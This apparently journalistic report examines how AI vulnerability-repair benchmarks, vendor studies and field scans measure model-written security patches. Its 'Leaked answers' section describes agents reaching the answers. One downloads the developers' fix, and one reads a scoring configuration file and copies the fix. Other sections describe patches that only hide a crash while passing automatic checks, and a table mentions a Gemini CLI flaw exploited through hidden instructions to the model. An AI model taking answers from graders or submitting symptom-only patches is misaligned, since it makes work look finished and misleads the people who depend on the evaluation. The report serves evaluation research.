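About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash still failed the developer's test. A benchmark that checked only for the crash would miss these failures and make the task look nearly solved. The regression tests caught few faulty patches, since all three models passed them about 95% of the time or more.

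From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the share of developer's tests passed rose by 16.9. Le and colleagues write that results on the developer's tests improve much more slowly than crash-stopping, but that is true only from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. Most of the gain on the developer's tests came with Opus 4.7, which suggests that it was better at finding the intended repair as well as at stopping crashes. But each model was run only once, and Opus models are larger than Sonnet models.

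Some of the developers' fixes may have been in the models' training data. This could raise all the scores, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, because a model that reproduced a developer's fix would also pass the developer's test.

### How the set-up changes the score

The researchers also kept the model the same (Claude Sonnet 4.0) and changed what it received.

| Bugs | What the agent received | Crash stopped | Developer's test passed |
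|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (25) | Bug report | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| C and C++ (25) | Bug report and build instructions | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C and C++ (25) | Bug report, build instructions and PoC as an input file | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62) | Bug report | 72.6% | 40.3% |
| Go (62) | Bug report and build instructions | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go (62) | Bug report, build instructions and PoC as readable code | 95.2% | 48.4% |

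In C and C++, where each project has its own way of compiling and testing, build instructions added 20 percentage points to the share of crashes the agent stopped. That is five more bugs in a single run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Go and Rust have standard commands that an agent can guess, and in Rust the instructions raised the share only from 80% to 84%.

The PoC made a large difference only when the agent could read it. In Go, it was a short program that called the flawed function, so it showed how the function was used and what should happen. In C and C++, it was usually a file of raw data, and the bug report already included output from a memory checker showing where the program had crashed.

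The Go agent could also run the PoC on its own patch, and the benchmark used that same PoC for scoring. This probably explains why having the PoC helped the agent stop crashes much more than it helped it pass the developers' tests. The agent stopped 43 crashes without the PoC and 59 with it, but the number of those patches that also passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

### Leaked answers and false failures

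Some of the worst scoring errors came from mistakes in the harness. Le and colleagues describe five, all from runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in three of them the agent found the answer.

One agent was repairing a Go compression library with web search enabled. Its first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' fix. In its final report, the agent cited the page and said its patch followed the same approach. The patch passed both the PoC and the developers' test.

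Another agent had the full project history of bluemonday, a program that removes unsafe content from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue, so the agent searched the history for it, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed that commit almost line for line. A human developer would reasonably have done the same, so the problem was that the benchmark included the history.

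In the third case, an early version of the harness gave the agent access to the folder with the scoring files. The agent had instructions to look there for information about building the project. It opened a configuration file that gave the location of the developers' fix, and its patch was identical to that fix.

The other two mistakes made good work look bad. Claude Code asks a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check each command for safety before running it. The harness had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes for a reply before going ahead. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the study's usual limit of 30 minutes per bug, and the failure would look like a lack of skill. The delay didn't appear in the agent's log, and Le and colleagues found it only by comparing running times with the record of requests to the models. A similar fault might explain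 why DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of time in Claude Code in the original PatchEval study.

In the last case, the agent correctly repaired a flaw in the web framework Fiber and, as instructed, wrote a test for it. The developers had changed the same test file, so the harness could not insert their version and recorded the patch as a failure. The researchers now restore such files before adding the developers' test.

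These faults affected about 5% to 32% of cases in a full run, and the clashing tests were the most common. That is enough to change the ranking of models whose scores differ by a few points. For the controlled experiments, Le and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, deleted the project history and hid the scoring files.

### Thirteen benchmarks and datasets

The researchers then looked for the same weaknesses in 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Five have been used with agents, five were designed for older repair tools, and three are collections of flaws that provide no way to run the code. None of the five used with agents handled all nine problems on the researchers' list.

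SEC-bench and two other benchmarks judge a patch only by whether the proof of concept still triggers a report from a memory checker. Six benchmarks, including SEC-bench, leave the full project history in place. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level, so an agent with a command line can download a fix even when its web search tool is off.

A weakness in a benchmark can complicate other findings, even without proof that any agent used it. For example, 22.0% of Codex's SEC-bench patches closely resembled the developers' fix, compared with 8.3% when the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the relevant code. Shen and colleagues suspect that access to the whole project helped the model recall fixes from its training data. If the project history was still there during their runs, Codex could also have looked up some of those fixes.

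### Can a developer's test reject a sound patch?

The main objection to developers' tests is that they may reject good patches that work differently from the developers' own, such as a version of `greet` that makes room for a long name instead of cutting it short. *PatchEval-Verified* uses revised tests for this reason.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' tests may be too narrow and others incomplete. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch is close to what the developers wanted, and recommend reading the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.7's share of good patches was between 60.7% and 90.2%. The true share could be even lower, since a bad patch can pass an incomplete test.

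The researchers also note that the 112 bugs probably come from better-maintained projects than average, because each project had to build reliably and have a developer's test. The percentages also depend on the agent and model used, and small differences may be due to chance. The researchers therefore put more weight on large differences between set-ups than on the scores.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 209 flaws from 20 projects and ran three repair systems on it. Over 40% of the patches that passed the PoC and regression tests failed the developer's test. The researchers found that over 70% of the patches that also passed the developer's test behaved the same way as the developer's own patch, so passing that test is a fairly good sign that a patch is sound. But they didn't compare the patches that failed it, so the results don't show how often the test rejects a sound repair.

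PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues built, measures more directly whether a patch fixes the flaw because it doesn't depend on a single developer's test. Its 213 tasks are flaws in C and C++ programs. For each one, the researchers checked the developers' fix by hand and removed unrelated changes to make a reference patch. They then used fuzzing to generate more inputs that crash the flawed program, as well as harmless inputs. An agent's patch must stop all the crashes, give the same output as the reference patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's unit tests.

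Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best: 97.2% of its patches stopped the crash and 59.2% passed every check. Shen and colleagues deliberately made these tasks harder than average by choosing flaws whose fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Raising the budget from $5 to $15 per task lifted Codex's score only to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 added nothing.

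Comparing outputs could also reject a sound patch that behaves differently from the reference. The researchers examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and judged that none of them fixed the flaw. This suggests that strict behavioural checks reject few sound patches, at least when someone has carefully prepared the reference. Developers' tests don't get that preparation, so the result may not carry over to them. Accepting faulty patches was more of a problem, since 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place.

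Trade press coverage of the results left out much of this uncertainty. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in Help Net Security that the failure rate on developers' tests was "the number to look at" when considering an AI patching tool. The article doesn't mention that a test might reject a sound patch. Its advice to buyers is more careful. They should ask a vendor whether the score includes the developers' tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or project history, what build instructions the prompt included, and how the benchmark counted timeouts and harness errors.

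### Crashes in the Linux kernel

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter comparison. Their benchmark has 534 Linux kernel crashes found by syzbot, a service that automatically fuzzes the kernel and reports crashes to its developers. The researchers rebuilt the kernel with each patch and ran the PoC 25 times. They then had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the patch had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, ignoring differences such as variable names. The model's verdict matched the human verdict on 71 of 79 patches from an earlier study.

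Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes, but only 19.9% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix. This gap is much larger than the one Le and colleagues found, mainly because a sound repair written differently doesn't count as a match. Huang and colleagues therefore treat 19.9% and 74.2% as lower and upper bounds on the share of valid patches.

Gemini 3 Pro stopped 75.0% of the kernel crashes when it could test its patches against the PoC while working, up from 58.1% without that feedback. (The paper's headline gain of 29% is relative; the difference is 16.9 percentage points.) The share of patches matching the developers' fix rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra patches only suppressed the crash. That is plausible, but sound patches that differ from the developers' fix would produce the same numbers.

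Telling the agent which files the developers had changed had the opposite effect. The agent stopped fewer crashes, 69.4% instead of 75.0%, but matched the developers' fix slightly more often, in 17.2% of cases. The file list may have made it less likely to block the crash somewhere else.

A model's patch can also match the developers' fix because the model memorised it. Gemini 3 Pro matched 16.7% of the fixes from before its training data ended and 13.6% of the later ones. Shen and colleagues treat close resemblance as a warning sign of memorisation, whereas Huang and colleagues count it as success. Both can be right about the same patch, because a memorised fix still repairs the flaw but is poor evidence that the model could repair a new one.

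### How patches miss the cause

Experts can judge a patch without requiring it to resemble the developers' version. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to assess two agents' patches for 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. The agents, Codex and the researchers' own Kumushi, both used GPT-5.2.

The two agents did almost equally well on automatic checks. Codex produced 153 patches that passed the PoC, the existing tests and 12 hours of fuzzing, and Kumushi produced 152. Three raters with experience in security research then labelled each patch without knowing which agent had written it. They judged that 57 of the 305 patches (19%) fixed only a symptom. Codex wrote 34 of these and Kumushi wrote 23.

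The raters also compared the two patches for each of the 144 flaws that both agents had patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and called the rest equal. Kumushi runs many variations of the crashing input and gives the model a ranked list of functions that might contain the cause. It also gives the model advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't get, and it cost $4.02 per flaw on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex. The preference therefore doesn't show how much the ranked list helped.

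The table compares the types of bad patch in this study with those in the kernel benchmark, though the matches are approximate. Huang and colleagues describe three common types but don't count how often each occurs.

| What the patch does | Kernel benchmark | Root-cause study, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a check or early exit where the program crashes | Common | 20 |
| Protects one user of the faulty code but leaves the code itself unrepaired | Not listed | 9 |
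| Replaces a bad value with an acceptable one | Common | 8 |
| Copes with damaged data after the damage has happened | Not listed | 8 |
| Stops the crash but leaves other data or error handling inconsistent | Common | Not listed |
| Other, such as blocking only the known input | Not listed | 12 |

Guards at the crash site are the largest group in the root-cause study and are also common in PatchBench. Of 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 added an incomplete guard near the crash site. Crash reports probably encourage this. On SEC-bench, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function named in the report, and that share was still 64% when the developers had made their repair elsewhere.

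An agent can also find the cause and still patch the symptom. In the audio library libsndfile, a badly formed file could make a loop run past the end of a buffer. Codex worked out that the program should reject such files when it first reads their settings, but after looking at more of the code, it dropped most of that check and put limits inside the loop. Kumushi added the full check at the start. Codex did better on a crash in the programming language mruby. It wrote its own tool to inspect the compiled program and traced the crash back to the compiler, while Kumushi only added a guard where the program crashed.

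A benchmark that checks only for a crash can also reject a correct patch. Gemini 3 Pro failed to resolve 52 of the kernel crashes, with ten attempts at each. In some of these cases, its patch fixed the original bug, but the same input then triggered an older, unrelated one. The benchmark counted these patches as failures because the kernel still crashed.

How often bad patches get through also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of a US government contest for systems that find and repair flaws, reports that human reviewers found errors in 26 of 57 patches from one system and 20 of 53 from another, though all of these patches had passed every automatic check. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that competed in the same contest. Only 1 of its 33 patches for flaws that the organisers had planted looked right but was wrong, compared with 10 of its 14 patches for flaws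 that nobody had planted.

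## Why did 1Password and Trail of Bits disagree about AI-written patches?

On 6 August 2026 1Password, which sells a password manager, reported that two leading models had fully repaired a flaw in only 26.0% of attempts. On 15 September the security consultancy Trail of Bits replied in a review titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading" that 86% of the patches counted had blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. The two companies defined success differently and disagreed about whether the models had worked under fair conditions.

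### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, was the first project of 1Password's new research unit, Off-by-1 Labs. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on six serious flaws in open-source software, five with CVE numbers and one with a GitHub advisory.

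| Software | What the flaw allowed | Public since (2026) | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Escape from the browser's sandbox | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Spring AI | Running code remotely without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | A local user gaining higher privileges | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ | Running code remotely after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
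| Exim, a mail server | Running code remotely without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI | Running code through hidden instructions to the model | 23 April | 10.0 |

Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that academic studies often use flaws 6 to 18 months old, so the models may have memorised the fixes. The team also wanted hard cases, so they took only flaws whose official fix "had to touch multiple files, functions, or code paths" and made non-trivial changes. The results are therefore weak evidence about one-line repairs like the one for `greet`.

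The models worked in three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration of the code. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style and in how complete and accurate their information was. Each model ran each combination of method and prompt 20 times, producing 540 patches per flaw and a total of 6,480 across all models and flaws. The whole experiment cost about $16,000, based on 1Password's average costs for writing and checking a patch.

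A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaves. The table shows the results for 6,080 patches. The last three rows are calculated from the totals in 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news report, and add up to 1Password's figure of 53.9%.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw, behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
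| Fixed the flaw, but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw | About 49% |
| Fixed the flaw, but added a new one | About 2% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | About 2% |

The researchers had removed the other 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. Even if all 400 had been clean fixes, including them would have raised the headline success rate only to 30.6%.

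Some of the successes were also fragile. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), more than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked access to the dangerous code but left it in place. For Spring AI, both models often neutralised selected characters in the user's input, when a proper fix would have replaced the unsafe component that evaluates the input.

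### Models as graders

The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it, working in a fresh session, and one from the other model. The published figures are averages of the two grades. Mierczuk and colleagues chose this design because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* criticizes the grading most harshly, drawing on the paper's own account of its errors. The automatic grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. Agreement may be higher across all the patches, because the researchers chose to review patches on which the two models disagreed, and those were probably harder to grade.

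The reference answer for Copy Fail was wrong too. The kernel developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (a count or position that is wrong by one), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders had only the first version, and they caught the error in 24 of the 248 AI-written patches that repeated it.

The graders missed 224 patches that introduced a new flaw. Counting them would raise the share of patches with a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8.2%. If the graders had called all of those patches clean, correcting the mistake would lower the headline success rate from 26.0% to about 22.3%. The Chrome results have a similar problem. About 40% of the patches that used the right general design only moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders accepted many of them.

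flyingpenguin concludes that 1Password knowingly published false figures. But the researchers reported these errors in the paper, and both errors made the models look better than they were. Correcting them would make the results worse for AI patching, although the grading may contain other mistakes that went the other way.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, found further faults in the FLAWED paper, including arithmetic errors and a claim that there was "very little prior work" on the subject. The paper has only 19 references, doesn't cite Meta's AutoPatchBench, and describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". These are good reasons to trust the paper less, but they don't show what the right success rate would be.

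### The Trail of Bits review

Trail of Bits had a stake in the dispute as OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, an initiative that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists curl, Python and Sigstore among the 19 projects covered in the first week. Mierczuk and colleagues had used two of the initiative's patches as a case study of the limits of AI patching. All three had worked at Trail of Bits, according to Hussain, who had also worked there.

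In the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler summarises the review's objections. Some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, and some forbade testing. The researchers also left the reasoning settings at their defaults, which were medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.8.

1Password's own figures give some idea of how much the misleading prompts mattered. The success rate was 31% when the prompt contained only vetted, correct guidance, 24.7% when it gave no guidance on the fix, and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. By these figures, dropping every misleading prompt would raise the headline success rate from 26.0% to 31% at most.

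However, flyingpenguin's post on the August version of the paper gives a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% and the 31% must come from different prompts or different definitions of success. If the higher figure is fairer, misleading prompts lowered the headline figure a great deal.

The effect of forbidding tests is also unclear, but it could be large. In the original PatchEval study, test feedback more than doubled the number of flaws that Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired. Developers do sometimes give an agent bad advice or a project that is hard to test, so these conditions are worth studying. But the average over all nine prompts depends on how many bad ones the researchers included, and nobody knows how common such prompts are in practice.

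### How 26% and 86% can both be right

Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) as blocking the supplied exploit, but a patch can do this without fixing the underlying flaw. According to Wheeler, the review includes a warning that the 86% figure greatly overstates how many patches fully fixed the flaw. The table lists the published figures from the strictest definition of success to the loosest.

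| What counts as success | Success rate | Patches counted |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fix, according to 1Password's research page | 17% | 1Password's set |
| Complete fix, no wrong change in behaviour, no new flaw | 26.0% | 6,080 |
| Complete fix, no new flaw | 46.1% | 6,080 |
| Original flaw fixed, whatever else changed | 48.5% | 6,080 |
| Supplied exploit blocked | 86% | 3,067 |

About 20 percentage points of the gap between 26.0% and 86% come from patches that fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour. Another 37 points could come from patches that stopped the known exploit without closing the flaw. The second figure is rough because the two companies counted different sets of patches and the graders made mistakes.

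A large gap between these two standards is normal. When Shen and colleagues applied both to the same patches on PatchBench, the gap averaged 38 points. The gap between 1Password's and Trail of Bits' results is 60 points, so the different standards probably explain much of the disagreement but perhaps not all of it.

The review covered 3,067 patches, about half of 1Password's set. Wheeler mentions one exclusion, for cases where the agent seems to have used the official fix. 1Password found 400 such cases, so the review must have either counted many more patches as copied or left some out for other reasons. If it left out harder flaws, the rate for the full set would be lower.

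The 86% may also be high because agents could check their patches before they were graded. The study's software lets researchers give an agent a script that reproduces the flaw.

### What 1Password changed

1Password updated its study on 26 October but kept the 26.0% figure. Unlike the original, the paper's new title limits the claim to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". 1Password doesn't mention Trail of Bits in the revised blog post, but it partly concedes the point about working conditions, writing after feedback that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It described them as plausible conditions for developers, who may use default settings, have a limited budget or be wrong about the cause or the fix.

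The revised post also says the researchers had originally expected a success rate above 67%, which the results contradicted. But in the August paper, they predicted that models would fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time, and the results confirmed this. Hoodlet co-wrote the August paper but not the October updates.

1Password has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so other researchers can grade them again with better tests. That would do more to settle the disagreement than reinterpreting the averages.

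### How the limit to complex flaws disappeared

Many news reports presented the results as a finding about AI patches in general. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* said "AI without oversight creates patches that rarely fix the issue entirely". eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* did not mention the test's focus on "complex vulnerabilities" in its headline or main takeaways, but had a section on them further down. CyberScoop first told readers that generative AI was more likely to leave or create a flaw than to close one, and then explained that the test used six "high-complexity" CVEs.

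The August paper and 1Password also contributed to this problem. The paper's title didn't limit its claim to complex flaws, and its abstract ended with a warning about highly automated patching in general. 1Password states on its research page that "54% of AI-generated patches" leave a flaw, add one, or both, without mentioning that all six flaws were complex. The same page gives 20% as the share of patches that change the program's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability", but 20% is the share of all patches. Among those that fixed the flaw without adding another, it was about 44%.

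The headline of 山下's December report also left out the correction and said that three out of four AI patches were defective. The report itself used the paper's revised title and explained that the flaws were complex.

Wheeler's guide is more careful. It tells developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and notes that news summaries often omitted the word "complex". It reports the 26.0% along with the review's objections, and adds that every agent tested failed the same 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks. It also says that many flaws need only a small, local change and that models can be especially good at those. But it doesn't mention that the models graded the patches themselves, which readers need to know to judge how exact the 26.0% is.

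### Where the two sides agree

Neither company treats a blocked exploit as proof of a full repair. The remaining failure rate is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that models fail partly because they follow bad advice. When 1Password's prompt included a plausible but wrong fix, the success rate fell to 7.4%, from 24.7% with no guidance. Grading errors could explain a drop that large only if they differed greatly between the two kinds of prompt. Some agents kept to the wrong instruction even after their tools had returned information that contradicted it.

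Regardless of how the patches were graded, models often fixed the code path shown in the reproduction script but missed a neighbouring path to the same flaw or related code in another file.

Neither figure shows whether models patch worse than people do, because the study had no human comparison group. People make similar mistakes. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail had its own bug. According to flyingpenguin, the developers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, and their replacement let a client crash the server. These two examples are far too few to estimate how often human patches succeed.

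Both companies also keep experts involved. Trail of Bits says that in Patch the Planet "our experts" direct the process and sort the findings, and 1Password recommends review by engineers who know the code. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for complex flaws this review can take as much understanding as writing the fix by hand. Each attempt costs about $2.50 on average and 26% succeed, so a clean fix costs roughly $10 to generate, not counting the expert's time to pick it out from the faulty ones.

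## Do benchmark scores predict work on live software?

Fixing a flaw in live software requires someone to find it, convince the developers who maintain the project that it matters, and get a repair into a release. In 1Password's study, nobody had to accept or release the patches. AI companies have still used benchmark scores to judge how capable and how dangerous their models are. Since spring 2026, there have been enough field results to compare with those scores.

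### Scores in safety evaluations

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. Finding security flaws is one of these abilities, because attackers need it as much as defenders do. When Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models in 2024, one cybersecurity test was to pick out vulnerable pieces of code. The company found no strong dangerous capabilities overall.

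A low score on a snippet test is poor evidence that a model is harmless. Wrong labels and missing context can lower even an excellent model's score. A model that misjudges single functions can still find real flaws as part of a larger system that checks its findings, as in AISLE's cheap scan of FreeBSD.

By 2026, scores had become too high to tell strong models apart. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.6 that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model scored close to the maximum on nearly all of the company's cyber tests. Mythos solved all 35 of the challenges it tried from Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, in all ten attempts. Anthropic judged Cybench no longer informative enough and shifted its focus from static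 benchmarks to real software.

Anthropic's later system cards reflect that change. The July card for Claude Opus 5 listed five cyber evaluations, but not Cybench or the larger CyberGym. Four of the five, including OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, use real programs, and Anthropic reported all four again for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model has to find a flaw in a program by itself, and the lowest level of success is to make the program crash. Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5 got at least that far in 80% of runs, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The test is much closer to real work than a question about one function, but Anthropic has not released it, so outsiders can't check its items or repeat the results.

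OpenAI also stopped relying on benchmarks alone. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation that combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark. Worried that the model had already seen the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

### CyberGym near its ceiling

CyberGym shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful for comparing models. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version does not crash on the same input.

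Anthropic reports that, with one attempt per flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. In August 2026 the security vendor TrendAI announced a score of 97%, nearly four points above the previous leader. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, reports that the company's system used seven models from four providers, so the score doesn't measure any one model alone.

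The remaining failures may have little to do with skill. Epoch AI estimated in June that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, which would put the realistic maximum near 95%. TrendAI's result suggests that the maximum is slightly higher. Epoch AI also noted that frontier models make the program crash in at least 95% of tasks, though not always through the intended flaw, and that the prompt doesn't make clear that only the intended flaw counts. Set-up also affects scores. Opus 4.6's published score later rose from 67% to 74% with no change to the model.

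CyberGym tests only one step of the work. The agent starts with a description of the flaw, so TrendAI's score of 97% doesn't mean that its system would find 97% of the flaws in an unfamiliar program. CyberGym also doesn't test repair. Claude Fable 5 did well on the cyber tests that Anthropic highlighted at its launch. The security company Endor Labs used a different benchmark to test whether the model could repair flaws in real code without breaking it. In Claude Code, the model scored 59.8% on the benchmark's functional measure but only 19.0% on its security measure. Endor Labs points out that the launch tests mostly measured other skills.

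### 37,966 findings and 629 patches

The largest public set of field results comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each finding from discovery to repair. The table shows the dashboard's figures for 2 November 2026, which cover a year of searching by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
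|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without the firms' review, so not every report passed through every stage. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that nobody has yet had time to report many of the confirmed flaws.

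The firms reviewed only about 17% of all findings, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German website. They confirmed 94.2% of those, so the false alarm rate looks far lower than in most benchmarks. But under the generous definition in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take time to appear.

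VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is much more critical. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks them down as follows:

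- 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn
- 217 marked as fixed
- 193 not yet reported

The figures of 217 and 629 are compatible because, according to KIberblick, the 217 are the patched flaws that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. But the two counts grew at very different rates. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in September, and VulnCheck's November count was only 15 higher. Over about the same period, Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

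Maintainers are therefore fixing these flaws much faster than VulnCheck's count suggests, but new reports still arrive faster than patches. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November, Anthropic had sent about 3,500 more reports and maintainers had released 532 more patches. The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%.

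Dividing the patches by all 37,966 candidates gives less than 2%, but this is a poor measure of the models because most candidates never reached a maintainer. The dashboard also excludes flaws that Glasswing partners find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. The partners received free access to the model, and outsiders cannot count their findings as they can those on the dashboard.

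### No false positives at radare2, 19 rejections at curl

The same search can produce very different results for different projects. A good result came from radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs. One person maintains its more than one million lines of code as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer describes requesting a scan from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends maintainers findings to check themselves. About two weeks later, 372 reports arrived.

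Each report explained the flaw and included a way to reproduce it and the output of a memory checker. pancake tested every one and found no false positives. The maintainer had already used static analysis and fuzzing on the code for years, and had fixed the bugs that an OpenAI programme found earlier in 2026.

The maintainer, pancake, could not simply accept the suggested patches. Some fixed a symptom rather than the cause, some ignored important design decisions, and some left similar bugs in nearby code, much like the failed patches in the benchmarks. The maintainer's employer set aside two weeks for the work, and with the help of AI agents, pancake fixed about 200 flaws in four days. But following up one report could uncover four more bugs, and the list grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that need a broader redesign.

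curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had a worse experience. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports, according to Poireault. Of the 34 that Stenberg had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were awaiting assessment. Even if all nine prove real, fewer than half of the 34 will have been vulnerabilities.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. One likely reason is that earlier tools had left few real flaws in curl to find. The two maintainers may also have applied different standards. A reproducible crash proves that a bug exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it, and a maintainer can reasonably reject a report of a harmless bug. According to Garrity, one of the four false alarms Mythos raised on curl in the spring was a real but harmless bug.

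A benchmark uses preset labels to define what counts as a flaw, and it scores the model against them regardless of whose standard they follow. In live work, the maintainer decides by their own standard whether a finding leads to a fix.

### Three models, one shared finding

A model's score also doesn't show which flaws it will find. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks. The models produced 446 findings, Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues.

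Only one of these issues was found by all three models. Another 20 were found by two models, and the remaining 100 (83%) were each found by only one. Mythos had the most findings that passed the checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one of the projects. GLM-5.3, which cost $22 to run compared with $303 for Mythos, found issues that both of the others missed.

The small overlap suggests that many flaws remained. The three models' lists add up to 143 entries (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), or about 48 per model. If the code contained N issues and the models searched independently, two lists of 48 would share about 48²/N of them. The three pairs of lists actually shared 23 in total (20 + 3), so

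N ≈ 3 × 48² / 23 ≈ 300.

By this estimate, the three models together missed more than half the issues. The estimate is very rough because the models may not have found equal numbers of issues. It is too high if each model tends to find different kinds of flaws, and too low if some flaws are easy for all three to find.

Some of the disagreement may also be random, since Galea Curmi and Wilde found that two runs of the same agent setup can turn up quite different flaws. Mitchell doesn't mention repeated runs in Echo's comparison. Without them, Echo's result can't show how much of the difference comes from the models, because running one model three times might also have added many new findings.

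### The work outside the snippet

In a snippet test, someone has already chosen which code the model will examine. In live work, that choice can determine the result. In Semgrep's test, most models did far better when given only the flawed function than when given the whole file.

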